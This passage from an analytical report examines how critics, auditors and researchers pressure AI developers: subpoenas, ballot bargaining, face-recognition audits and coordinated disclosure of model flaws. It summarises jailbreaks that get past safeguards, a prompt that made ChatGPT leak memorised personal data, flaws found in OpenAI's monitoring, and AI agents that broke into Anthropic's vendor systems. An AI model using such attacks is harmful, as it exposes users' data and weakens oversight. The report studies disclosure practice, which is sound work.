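Encode handed over nothing. It sent a formal objection, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the matter was over once the period for gathering evidence ended. OpenAI's failure to pursue the material is equally consistent with its having only wanted to frighten Encode and with its lawyers having decided that a three-person nonprofit was not worth a court fight.

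### Cost, delay and dissent

Critics can face other harms even if they have no access to AI developers to lose. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news coverage linked it to the lawsuit, and suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. A group that publicises a subpoena may gain support, but insurers also learn of the risk.

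Calvin did not tell the full story until 10 October, about two months after the deputy's visit. He had waited for Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 53 because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to take over coverage of the bill. He was also trying to correct what Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written about the company's role, which was that it "worked to improve" SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements, while Kwon called the request a comment on harmonising standards.

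Neither group stopped criticising OpenAI, and the bill passed. Johnston thought the demands might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green". As with the non-disparagement clauses, nobody knows how many others kept quiet.

Calvin's thread reached OpenAI's own staff, which an objection sent to the company's lawyers could not have done. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He wrote that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that it had many ways to engage productively on something like SB 53. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known what its lawyers were doing. Kwon defended the subpoenas again after Achiam's post and did not apologise. Public criticism can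 therefore start an argument inside a company, but in this case it had no visible effect on the people who made the decision.

### Common Sense Media and the ballot

In January 2024, Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed to work together on AI guidance and teaching materials for families. The following year, they were on opposite sides when Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill on children's use of chatbots. Landymore described the bill as keeping minors away from AI models unless the developer could show that its safeguards worked. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* recounts that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, and that Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

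In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, bypassing the legislature and the governor. Common Sense Media prepared a ballot measure that included new bans on children using certain AI systems. OpenAI prepared a rival measure that largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both texts, if voters approved both measures, only the one with more "yes" votes would take effect. Common Sense Media's measure could therefore have won 58% of the vote and still not taken effect if OpenAI's had won 60%.

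An example with invented numbers shows why both sides might prefer a deal. Suppose Common Sense Media would gain 10 from the strict measure and OpenAI would lose 10, each side would spend 2 on a campaign, and the strict measure has an even chance of becoming law. If they fight, Common Sense Media can expect to gain 5 − 2 = 3 and OpenAI can expect to lose 5 + 2 = 7. Both would do better with any compromise that gives Common Sense Media between 3 and 7 and takes the same amount from OpenAI. If the strict measure's chance falls to 30%, Common Sense Media can expect to gain only 1 from fighting and OpenAI to lose 5, so the range drops to between 1 and 5. By this reasoning, OpenAI's rival measure could have improved the company's position in the talks even if it never reached a ballot, because it lowered the chance that the strict version would win.

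On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had replaced their separate proposals with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text. The measure would require companies to use technology to estimate or check users' ages, and to prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romantic relationships with them. It would give parents more control and ban advertising aimed at children. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* also listed independent safety audits, with the results going to the state attorney general, and a ban on selling minors' data without a parent's consent.

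If OpenAI's first measure mostly repeated existing law, the company conceded quite a lot by accepting audits and a ban on advertising. Common Sense Media's main concession was on access. Its own measure would have kept some AI systems away from children altogether, while the joint text mainly required companies to identify young users and treat them differently. For OpenAI, redesigning a product for teenagers is much less costly than losing them as users. Whether teenagers are worse off with a redesigned product than with no access depends on how well the age checks and safeguards work, which the audits were meant to establish.

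Two other California groups that have sponsored AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, objected to the joint measure. LAist reported that they sent lawmakers a letter arguing that it would shield technology companies from accountability. The disagreement may be partly about drafting, but a negotiation between two parties also leaves out everyone else's priorities. The deal also let OpenAI present its preferred rules as the work of a respected children's charity, which makes them harder for a legislator to oppose.

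### Where the bargaining power came from

The threat of a vote probably led OpenAI to negotiate. In 2025 Common Sense Media sought similar protections through the legislature, and OpenAI's lobbyists fought them. A few months later the group proposed them as a ballot measure, and OpenAI became a co-sponsor. Other circumstances had also changed. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) noted that regulators and parents were pressing AI companies hard over how chatbots treated minors, and OpenAI may have wanted credit for a children's safety law regardless of what Common Sense Media did. The earlier partnership may have made talks easier, but it had not been enough to win OpenAI's support for the 2025 bill.

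Common Sense Media controlled its ballot measure and could drop it in exchange for concessions, but the critics of OpenAI's restructuring had no such threat to withdraw. They were a loose collection of charities, unions, professors and former staff, and if OpenAI had satisfied one of them, the others could have carried on. Only the attorneys general could give OpenAI the promise it needed, that they would not object. The critics therefore had good reason to write publicly to the two offices and let officials do the private bargaining, even though the critics had no say in which demands the officials gave up.

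The advantage of this route is that Jennings and Bonta kept their power to ask for more after the deal. Common Sense Media lost much of that power when it gave up its own measure to get the joint one. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet Jennings's and Bonta's offices at least every quarter, and the company must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. It must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain has named the signs it will watch for, including full-time staff for the safety committee and a nonprofit chief executive other than Altman.

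## Researchers without special access: published audits and reported flaws

The critics of OpenAI's restructuring worked mostly from public documents, but other outsiders study the products that developers release to the public. Anyone who can open an account with a developer can test what its models do and publish the results without approval, though the developer can still close the account.

The access these researchers could lose, A in the earlier decision model, is usually small. An account costs a few dollars and a colleague probably has another one, whereas METR could not replace on-site access at Anthropic by asking a colleague. By that model, most of them should go public, with or without a private warning first. But the model leaves out lawsuits. A researcher with no contract has no written assurance against being sued, and may worry about that much more than about losing the account.

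### The face-recognition audits

The best-measured case dates from 2017, when Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that overall accuracy figures hid large differences between groups, so they collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin type. Each service got more than 99% of the lighter-skinned men right but misjudged between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women. Their paper, *Gender Shades*, named all three companies, even though Gebru had joined Microsoft's research division by the time it came out.

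On 19 December 2017, each company received a version of the paper that named no companies, along with the planned publication date. The results appeared with the companies' names in February 2018, about seven weeks later. In the meantime, the companies could respond but could not edit the paper or stop its publication.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company. Within seven months of the original audit, all three companies named in it had released new versions and narrowed the gaps between groups.

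| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | All errors, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | no test | 8.7% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | no test | 6.6% |

IBM gave the most detailed response. It reported that, in its own test, its new version misjudged about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, while the auditors' retest found 17%. IBM used its own set of politicians' portraits, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a customer who relied on IBM's would probably have been too optimistic. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had cut its errors on darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20. Megvii said little in public, but its error rate on darker-skinned women fell the most.

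Raji and Buolamwini didn't need permission to run the retest. METR and Redwood had far better access to OpenAI but could only relay the company's statement that it had fixed its monitoring.

The August 2018 results for Amazon and Kairos look much like the previous year's results for the three companies the audit named. If the whole industry had been improving as fast as those three, Amazon and Kairos should have done better. This is the best reason to think the audit caused the three companies' improvement.

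But two companies make a weak control group, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women might have fallen from 45% to 31%, nearly as large a drop as IBM's, or it might have stayed the same. The auditors also didn't choose the named companies at random. IBM and Microsoft had large research staffs and reputations to protect, so they might have fixed their products quickly without being named. IBM's error rate was only 5.5 percentage points lower than Kairos's, a difference of about 15 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test. The named companies also knew what kind of portraits the auditors used and could have tuned their products to them. However, Amazon and Kairos could also see the bad publicity about their competitors. If it led them to improve, the comparison makes naming look less effective than it was.

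The audit also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice, because the named companies got both. IBM announced its new version the same month the paper came out, so its engineers had probably begun work during the seven weeks of warning, facing a publication date that IBM couldn't move. This is much closer to the decision model's private approach with a credible deadline than to either public criticism or private engagement alone.

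Amazon disputed the second audit in early 2019. It said that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of its product, and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying a face, which was what police used the product for. Dozens of AI researchers then publicly defended the audit. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, when IBM and Microsoft also pulled back. Nobody can say how much the audits contributed to that decision. Raji and Buolamwini (2023), in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, still found it hard to turn audits into corporate accountability.

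### Reporting a flaw in a language model

*Gender Shades* borrowed its advance notice from computer security, and AJL, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded, later studied what else researchers on algorithmic harm could take from that field. In coordinated disclosure of a language model's flaw, the researcher first checks that the flaw is real by making several attempts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researcher then sends the developer a private report with examples and a proposed publication date. The developer tries to reproduce the problem and to block or fix it. On the agreed date, the researcher publishes, ideally without the details that would still help an attacker.

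In July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple kind of prompt made ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in fees. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor, so they hardly depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

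The researchers distinguished between blocking their prompt and fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI could block the prompt fairly easily, but the model had still memorised the text, and a different prompt might bring it out. A software patch usually replaces the faulty code, but when a developer says it has fixed a flaw in a language model, it may only mean that the reported example no longer works.

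Language models from different developers often share flaws, because the developers train them in similar ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built attacks on freely downloadable models and found that many of the attacks also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds such a flaw to report it separately to each affected organisation.

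The researcher then has to agree on a publication date with all the affected developers. Suppose four developers need 20, 40, 60 and 150 days to respond. If the researcher publishes on day 60, the slowest developer's users are exposed. Waiting until day 150 protects them but leaves everyone else uninformed for months, and gives four companies more time to leak the flaw. An attacker might also work out the flaw by comparing a model before and after its developer fixes it. Some copies will never get a fix, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

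*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a coordination centre that would pass flaw reports to every affected developer. This would save researchers much work and could hide their names from the companies. Somebody would still have to decide when to publish each flaw, and the centre would hold a collection of unfixed flaws that many people would like to steal.

### Bans, legal threats and safe harbours

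Developers' terms of service usually forbid things that a safety tester has to do, such as getting a model to produce dangerous material. This is hard for the companies to avoid, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt, so rules that catch the criminal will also catch some researchers.

In a few documented cases, AI companies have cut off people who exposed flaws in their models, or threatened to cut off people who probed them. Around the end of 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account, then closed others he opened to continue. In September 2024 OpenAI warned people who tried to make a new model reveal its hidden reasoning that they could lose access. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran AI bug-bounty programmes at Mozilla, which pay people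 for reporting flaws. He complained that the warning got in the way of safety testing.

The nearest thing to a legal threat came in February 2024, when The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. The Times replied that it had only used the products to look for copies of its articles.

None of these companies sued a researcher for testing a model. Southen's is the only one of the three cases in which anyone lost access, and he still published. But a list of bans leaves out any researchers who were deterred from starting. As with the contracts that barred former staff from criticism, even a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit can be enough to put someone off a project that pays nothing.

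In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows reasonable disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. The second is harder to offer because anyone can claim to be a researcher. They suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people in advance, and giving anyone who is suspended a reason and a fair appeal. Developers already run programmes that give selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues thought these were a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part.

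They say OpenAI widened its legal promise to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A private approach therefore seems to have won a concession before the public campaign began, though OpenAI knew the proposal would be published.

Lawmakers have been slower. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because companies' control of accounts hindered it more than the copyright rule did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators alongside protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, protected some whistleblowers but gave outside evaluators no safe harbour.

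### What researchers may publish about Anthropic

Anthropic offers a legal safe harbour in 2026, but mainly for people who look for ordinary security flaws. In its bug-bounty rules issued in May, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that complies with them, but it decides, "in our sole determination", who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues criticised similar wording at Anthropic and Meta in 2024, because researchers can't know beforehand whether the promise will cover them.

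These rules don't cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic welcomes reports of them by email, but it isn't clear that the safe harbour applies to the people who send them. A separate programme pays for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) limited it to invited researchers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* still described the programme as invite-only in October 2026. So researchers looking for bugs in Anthropic's website have a clearer legal promise than uninvited researchers checking whether Claude is safe. Under the May rules, Anthropic also doesn't promise to leave researchers' accounts open.

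When Longpre and colleagues reviewed company policies in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta also made legal promises to security researchers. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, its rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised its release, which OpenAI aimed to do within 90 days.

Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But a researcher may not tell anyone else that a flaw exists until Anthropic has confirmed in writing. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for that confirmation. It also tells researchers to follow the guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Those guidelines have long allowed publication as a last resort if a company has given no timetable after 180 days, but Anthropic's rules don't specify which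 text applies if the two conflict.

When Anthropic reports flaws to others, it keeps the decision to publish for itself. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details once a disclosure window has closed. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws. The low share of fixes may mostly reflect how fast AI now finds bugs, since many maintainers are volunteers with little time. But if Anthropic needed each maintainer's written permission to publish, it would have much less leverage over slow ones, and outside researchers have the same problem with Anthropic.

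A researcher who reports a flaw privately could say when they plan to publish it. Anthropic even asks, in its 2025 policy, that people mention any plans to publish. But to qualify for the safe harbour, a disclosure must also be "unconditional" and involve no threats. This rule is presumably aimed at people who demand money for their silence, and a polite 90-day notice shouldn't count as a threat. Still, Anthropic would decide whether it does, so a cautious researcher might leave out the deadline, which would put less pressure on the company to act.

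### Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic

Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup a few months old, tested these rules in October 2026. Its founders had worked for DOGE, the government cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages at Anthropic. They got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

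Cathedral reported this privately through the bug-bounty programme in early October and also told the software's makers, according to Inc. Russia. The Washington Post made the story public on 26 October. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It added that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

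The two sides agree on most of this but disagree about Cathedral's conduct and how alarming the result was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice.

Keeping access to a minimum may not be enough under Anthropic's rules. Researchers must avoid reading any communications or stored data except by accident, and must report it if they do. Slack messages and salary details are clearly covered. Cathedral could argue that its agents came across them by accident, or that nobody would have taken the finding seriously without proof of what an intruder could read. The second argument has some force, but the rules make no exception for it. Anthropic's charge of incomplete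 disclosure is harder to assess because neither side has published a list of the files the agents opened. Comparing that list with the one in Cathedral's report would settle the question.

The rules are less clear on whether testing the outside software was allowed. Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes systems that belong to third parties. The bounty rules of May 2026 have no such general exclusion, and they mention a discretionary payment of $100 for flaws that third parties fix. Whichever text applies, Anthropic can only promise not to sue on its own behalf, and the companies whose software Cathedral broke into could decide for themselves whether to sue.

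Neither side has said whether Anthropic gave Cathedral the written confirmation that Anthropic's rules require for publication. Anthropic reportedly complained about undisclosed activity, not early disclosure. Inc. Russia also relayed an unnamed official's account that the report had circulated among government agencies. If Cathedral sent the agencies the report before getting confirmation, it broke the ban on telling third parties, although many people would want the government to hear about a break-in at a leading AI developer.

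Both companies had something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he also saw connections to outside software as a problem across the industry.

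The case is a poor guide to what would happen to a less powerful critic. Cathedral needs nothing from Anthropic, can afford lawyers and has well-placed contacts in government. None of the coverage mentions a threat to sue Cathedral. If Anthropic accused a graduate student of breaking the same rules, the student would have much more reason to worry about who decides what counts as good faith.

Anthropic had cut off Cathedral's access weeks before the newspaper story, so it didn't need public pressure to act. Few companies would, since an intruder could use the same route whether or not anyone wrote about it. Anthropic also switched off the affected software until the suppliers said they had closed the gaps. TechRadar quoted Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security, who praised Anthropic's response but wanted independent verification that the routes were closed. An outsider would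 have to try to break in again to check this repair, whereas Raji and Buolamwini could check IBM's with an ordinary account.

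## Evidence from shareholders, software security and social movements

The face-recognition audits covered five companies. Researchers in other fields have studied private pressure and publicity across hundreds of companies and thousands of complaints. None of these companies was pressured over its AI work, and the people applying the pressure often had a power that most critics of AI developers lack, such as a shareholder vote.

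### Private talks backed by a vote

TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund for teachers and academics, usually succeeded when it negotiated with companies in private. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, studied its correspondence with 45 companies it contacted between 1992 and 1996 about corporate governance, meaning how a company is run and overseen. The fund reached an agreement more than 95% of the time, and in more than 70% of cases it did so without a shareholder vote on its proposal. Carleton and colleagues independently confirmed that at least 87% of the companies had acted to comply.

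A much larger sample produced a much lower success rate. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 "engagement sequences" (series of contacts with a company) that a large investor began with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Of these, 1,252 concerned environmental or social issues and 900 concerned governance, according to a summary of the paper on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (*Active Ownership*, 2015). Only 18% of the sequences, or about 390, succeeded. Cambridge Judge Business School, where Dimson works, described a successful engagement as one that changed a company's policy or actions. Success usually took two or three engagements and about a year and a half.

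The two definitions of success can't explain much of this gap, because most of the companies that dealt with TIAA-CREF did change something. The choice of requests probably matters more. A fund that approaches 45 companies about governance can concentrate on inexpensive changes, while an investor with over a thousand environmental and social complaints will have asked for some expensive ones. An evaluator who wants a developer to correct a sentence in a safety report should therefore expect better odds than one who wants it to delay a model, even if both use the same channel and are equally polite.

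Neither study measured what the same requests would have achieved if made publicly. TIAA-CREF's talks weren't purely private, since the companies knew that a proposal could go to a vote if they refused. This is close to the private approach with a credible deadline in the earlier decision model. The fund also risked very little by carrying out the threat, because a company can't confiscate a pension fund's shares for filing a proposal, whereas METR has no such protection against losing its access to OpenAI's models.

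Dimson and colleagues found that companies were more likely to agree to investors' requests if they had a reputation to worry about and the capacity to make the change. Investors who worked together also had more success on environmental and social issues. That last finding gives some support to the joint letter that AI evaluators published in September 2026, and is a reason to regret that OpenAI then agreed different terms with each of its four assessors.

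Agreeing to changes does not seem to have hurt the companies. Yeoh (2017), in *Active ownership academic study*, quotes the paper's estimate that their shares returned 2.3% more than those of similar-sized companies in the year after the first contact. An early draft, *Active Ownership* (2012), estimated an average of 1.8%, and 4.4% for successful engagements. In both versions, unsuccessful engagements had no measurable effect on returns. But companies presumably agreed most readily when the changes were good for business or when they were doing well enough to afford them. The results are therefore only weak evidence that shareholders would also gain from a concession that a company had strongly resisted.

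Haan points out in *Shareholder Proposal Settlements and the Private Ordering of Public Elections* that shareholders who settle privately give up their right to put the proposal to a vote, and potentially the rights of other shareholders who took no part in the negotiations. Common Sense Media did something similar when it dropped its own ballot measure for a joint one with OpenAI. But a private deal can still produce public information. Much of what Americans know about how listed companies spend on elections comes from disclosures that shareholders negotiated this way. An AI evaluator could likewise use a private meeting to ask a developer to publish some figure regularly, such as the number of times its agents exceeded their permissions, instead of asking for a single change that nobody outside the company will see.

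Investors also have a choice between complaining and selling. McCombs School of Business' *The Threat of Exit* describes a survey in which investors who held shares for at least two years used more channels to engage management than short-term investors did. An evaluator with a four-month contract is more like a short-term investor, though it may act like a long-term one if it hopes for a renewal. But it has no shares to sell and no vote, so shareholders' success rates probably overstate what an evaluator can get by asking. State attorneys general, or a group that can put a law on the ballot, are much more like TIAA-CREF.

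### Publication deadlines in software security

Software flaws allow a more direct comparison, because some become public before the software's maker, or vendor, has fixed them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from the security website SecurityFocus with those of CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Their 2010 journal version gave nearly the same result, estimating that the chance of a patch at any given moment rose by almost two and a half times.

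If a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, users wait 50 days on average. Disclosure would raise the daily chance to about 4.7% and cut the average wait to about 21 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. They thought this might be because CERT/CC communicated well with vendors and its analysis was valuable. If so, the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI flaws could speed up repairs as well as save researchers work.

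But nobody assigned these flaws to public or private disclosure at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis of data from Arora and colleagues, found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer. The blogger suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger estimated that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer using a better-fitting model.

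The direction of the adjusted effect is uncertain. The blogger used a Cox model, which estimates how quickly an event happens. A positive coefficient in such a model normally means that patches arrive sooner, and the published table gives private disclosure a positive coefficient on average. Either the blogger described the variable the wrong way round, or patches came sooner after private disclosure in this model. The reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes the original estimate, but it is still a useful warning that a simple comparison of public and private complaints can mislead, as in the earlier example of the 100 complaints.

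Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software and reports them to vendors. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors decide when a flaw became public, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team then gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, and later added a possible 14-day extension. By July 2025, by its own count, it had reported 2,131 flaws that vendors had fixed or might still fix, and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

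That is a success rate of 95.5%, but there is no control group to compare it with. The rate also leaves out flaws that vendors refused to fix, which came to 14 out of 376 from 2019 to 2021, according to Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero. Vendors may have been getting faster anyway as they automated their testing and updates. Schoen acknowledged that the team's reports may get unusually quick attention because vendors trust them and know the team will publish.

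The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed, reported in 2019 | Average days | Flaws fixed, reported in 2021 | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 61 | 71 | 11 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 46 | 85 | 16 | 76 |
| Google | 26 | 49 | 17 | 53 |
| Linux | 12 | 32 | 5 | 15 |
| Others | 54 | 63 | 14 | 29 |
| All | 199 | 67 | 63 | 52 |

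The large vendors improved much less than the overall average. Apple and Microsoft each became about a tenth faster, and Google became slightly slower at fixing flaws that its own team reported. About two-thirds of the overall improvement comes from "Others", a group of several dozen vendors and projects. Schoen warned that this group's figures may have fallen because the researchers looked at different products. Changes in the mix of large vendors hardly affected the average, which would have been 53 days in 2021 if each row had kept its 2019 share of the flaws.

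A change to Project Zero's rules in 2020 also had a rather unclear effect. The team began publishing details of a flaw on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed it on day 20. It hoped vendors would hurry so that users had more time to install the patch before attackers could read about the flaw. Willis (2021), also of Project Zero, reported no significant shift in how long patches took, and the team dropped the rule. Yet Schoen's figures, published a year later, show the average time to patch falling from 67 to 54 days between 2019 and 2020, the largest drop in the period. The samples were small enough for both descriptions to be fair. Vendors may respond about equally well to several versions of the rule, as long as the date is firm.

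In November 2026, Project Zero returned to the stricter rule of publishing flaws after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. It will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

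Vendors told the team that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared having to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and warned that vendors who couldn't meet the date might stop trying. Independent experts had doubts too. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up", as ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported. These are good objections to very short deadlines, but they would not justify letting the vendor choose the date.

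AI developers have adopted different rules for disclosing flaws they find in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days before disclosing serious flaws and 45 days for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The change does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, and its May rules set no date by which those outsiders will get permission to publish. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) by default gave other vendors the kind of open-ended timetable that a company might want for itself, though OpenAI kept the right to publish when it judged this to be in the public interest.

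Some complaints about AI developers would suit a deadline well. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring were specific, OpenAI could reproduce them, and it could fix them in weeks. A contract could have let the evaluators retest the system after 90 days and publish the result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A deadline would work less well for a complaint that OpenAI is racing towards superintelligence, because the two sides may never agree on what would count as a fix.

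Project Zero also has Google's funding and can usually examine a product without the vendor's help. Microsoft can't respond to a report it dislikes by cutting off the team's access to Windows, because the team can buy another copy. An evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI can lose its access to one of the very few leading developers. It would need a contract giving it the right to publish before it found anything, whereas Project Zero can announce its own policy.

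Once a software flaw is public, attackers can use it against the vendor's customers, so the vendor has to act even if it doesn't care about its reputation. A published jailbreak has a similar effect on an AI developer, but a published account of poor safety management mostly doesn't. A developer would therefore probably respond to criticism of its conduct more slowly than the estimates from software security imply.

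### Boycotts and the choice of target

Campaigners who have no shareholder vote and no software flaw to disclose can threaten a company's sales or reputation. David Baron and Daniel Diermeier, in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), worked out mathematically how such a campaign should proceed. The activist chooses a company, makes a demand, promises a reward for meeting it, such as public praise, and threatens harm if the company refuses. The company compares what it would lose by agreeing with what it would lose by resisting.

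Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign would cost its target 5, and that meeting the demand would cost company A 3 and company B 9. An activist who can run only one campaign will win against A and lose against B, and so will often choose A, even if B is doing more damage. A researcher who later counted successful campaigns would find that campaigns work very well, but would learn nothing about companies like B.

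The activist could still persuade B by threatening more harm, asking for less, or offering a reward worth more than 4. Common Sense Media's endorsement may have been such a reward for OpenAI. A critic who is never willing to praise a developer can only use threats, which makes Andrew Critch's complaint about the treatment of OpenAI in 2023 easier to understand. If campaigners target the company that is easiest to reach, openness puts a company at a disadvantage.

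In the model, a company might also resist a demand that would be cheap to meet, because resisting could deter later campaigns. Company A expects four campaigns over the next few years. Agreeing to every demand would cost 12. Fighting the first campaign would cost 5, so if that deters the other three, A saves 7. OpenAI's broad subpoenas to its critics are consistent with this strategy, but also with Jason Kwon's explanation that its lawyers were looking for evidence of funding from Musk.

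Some of the best evidence from real campaigns comes from Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which examines boycotts of American companies reported in newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to make concessions if the boycott received a lot of media attention, and if their reputation or sales had already been declining. Boycotts could work without a large fall in sales, because managers also worry about how coverage affects the company's image.

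This fits the case of OpenAI's exit contracts quite well, since the company was already under scrutiny when it gave way. But King's sample leaves out boycotts that newspapers didn't cover. Journalists may also give a boycott more coverage when it already looks likely to succeed. In that case, some of the apparent effect of publicity would be due to whatever made the campaign strong before it was covered.

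AI developers differ from most boycott targets in two ways. There are so few of them that a campaigner can't easily win a concession from a vulnerable company first and use it to embarrass dozens of rivals. And an evaluator who joins a boycott may soon need the same company's help, whereas a shopper can switch to another brand. The boycott results are therefore more useful to campaign groups such as Encode or The Midas Project than to an evaluator such as METR.

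### Confrontational groups and their moderate allies

Critics who cooperate with developers often worry that confrontational ones will discredit them. Some campaigners hope instead that a developer or the public will find moderate critics more reasonable once more extreme ones appear. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, positive if the confrontational group helps the moderates and negative if it hurts them.

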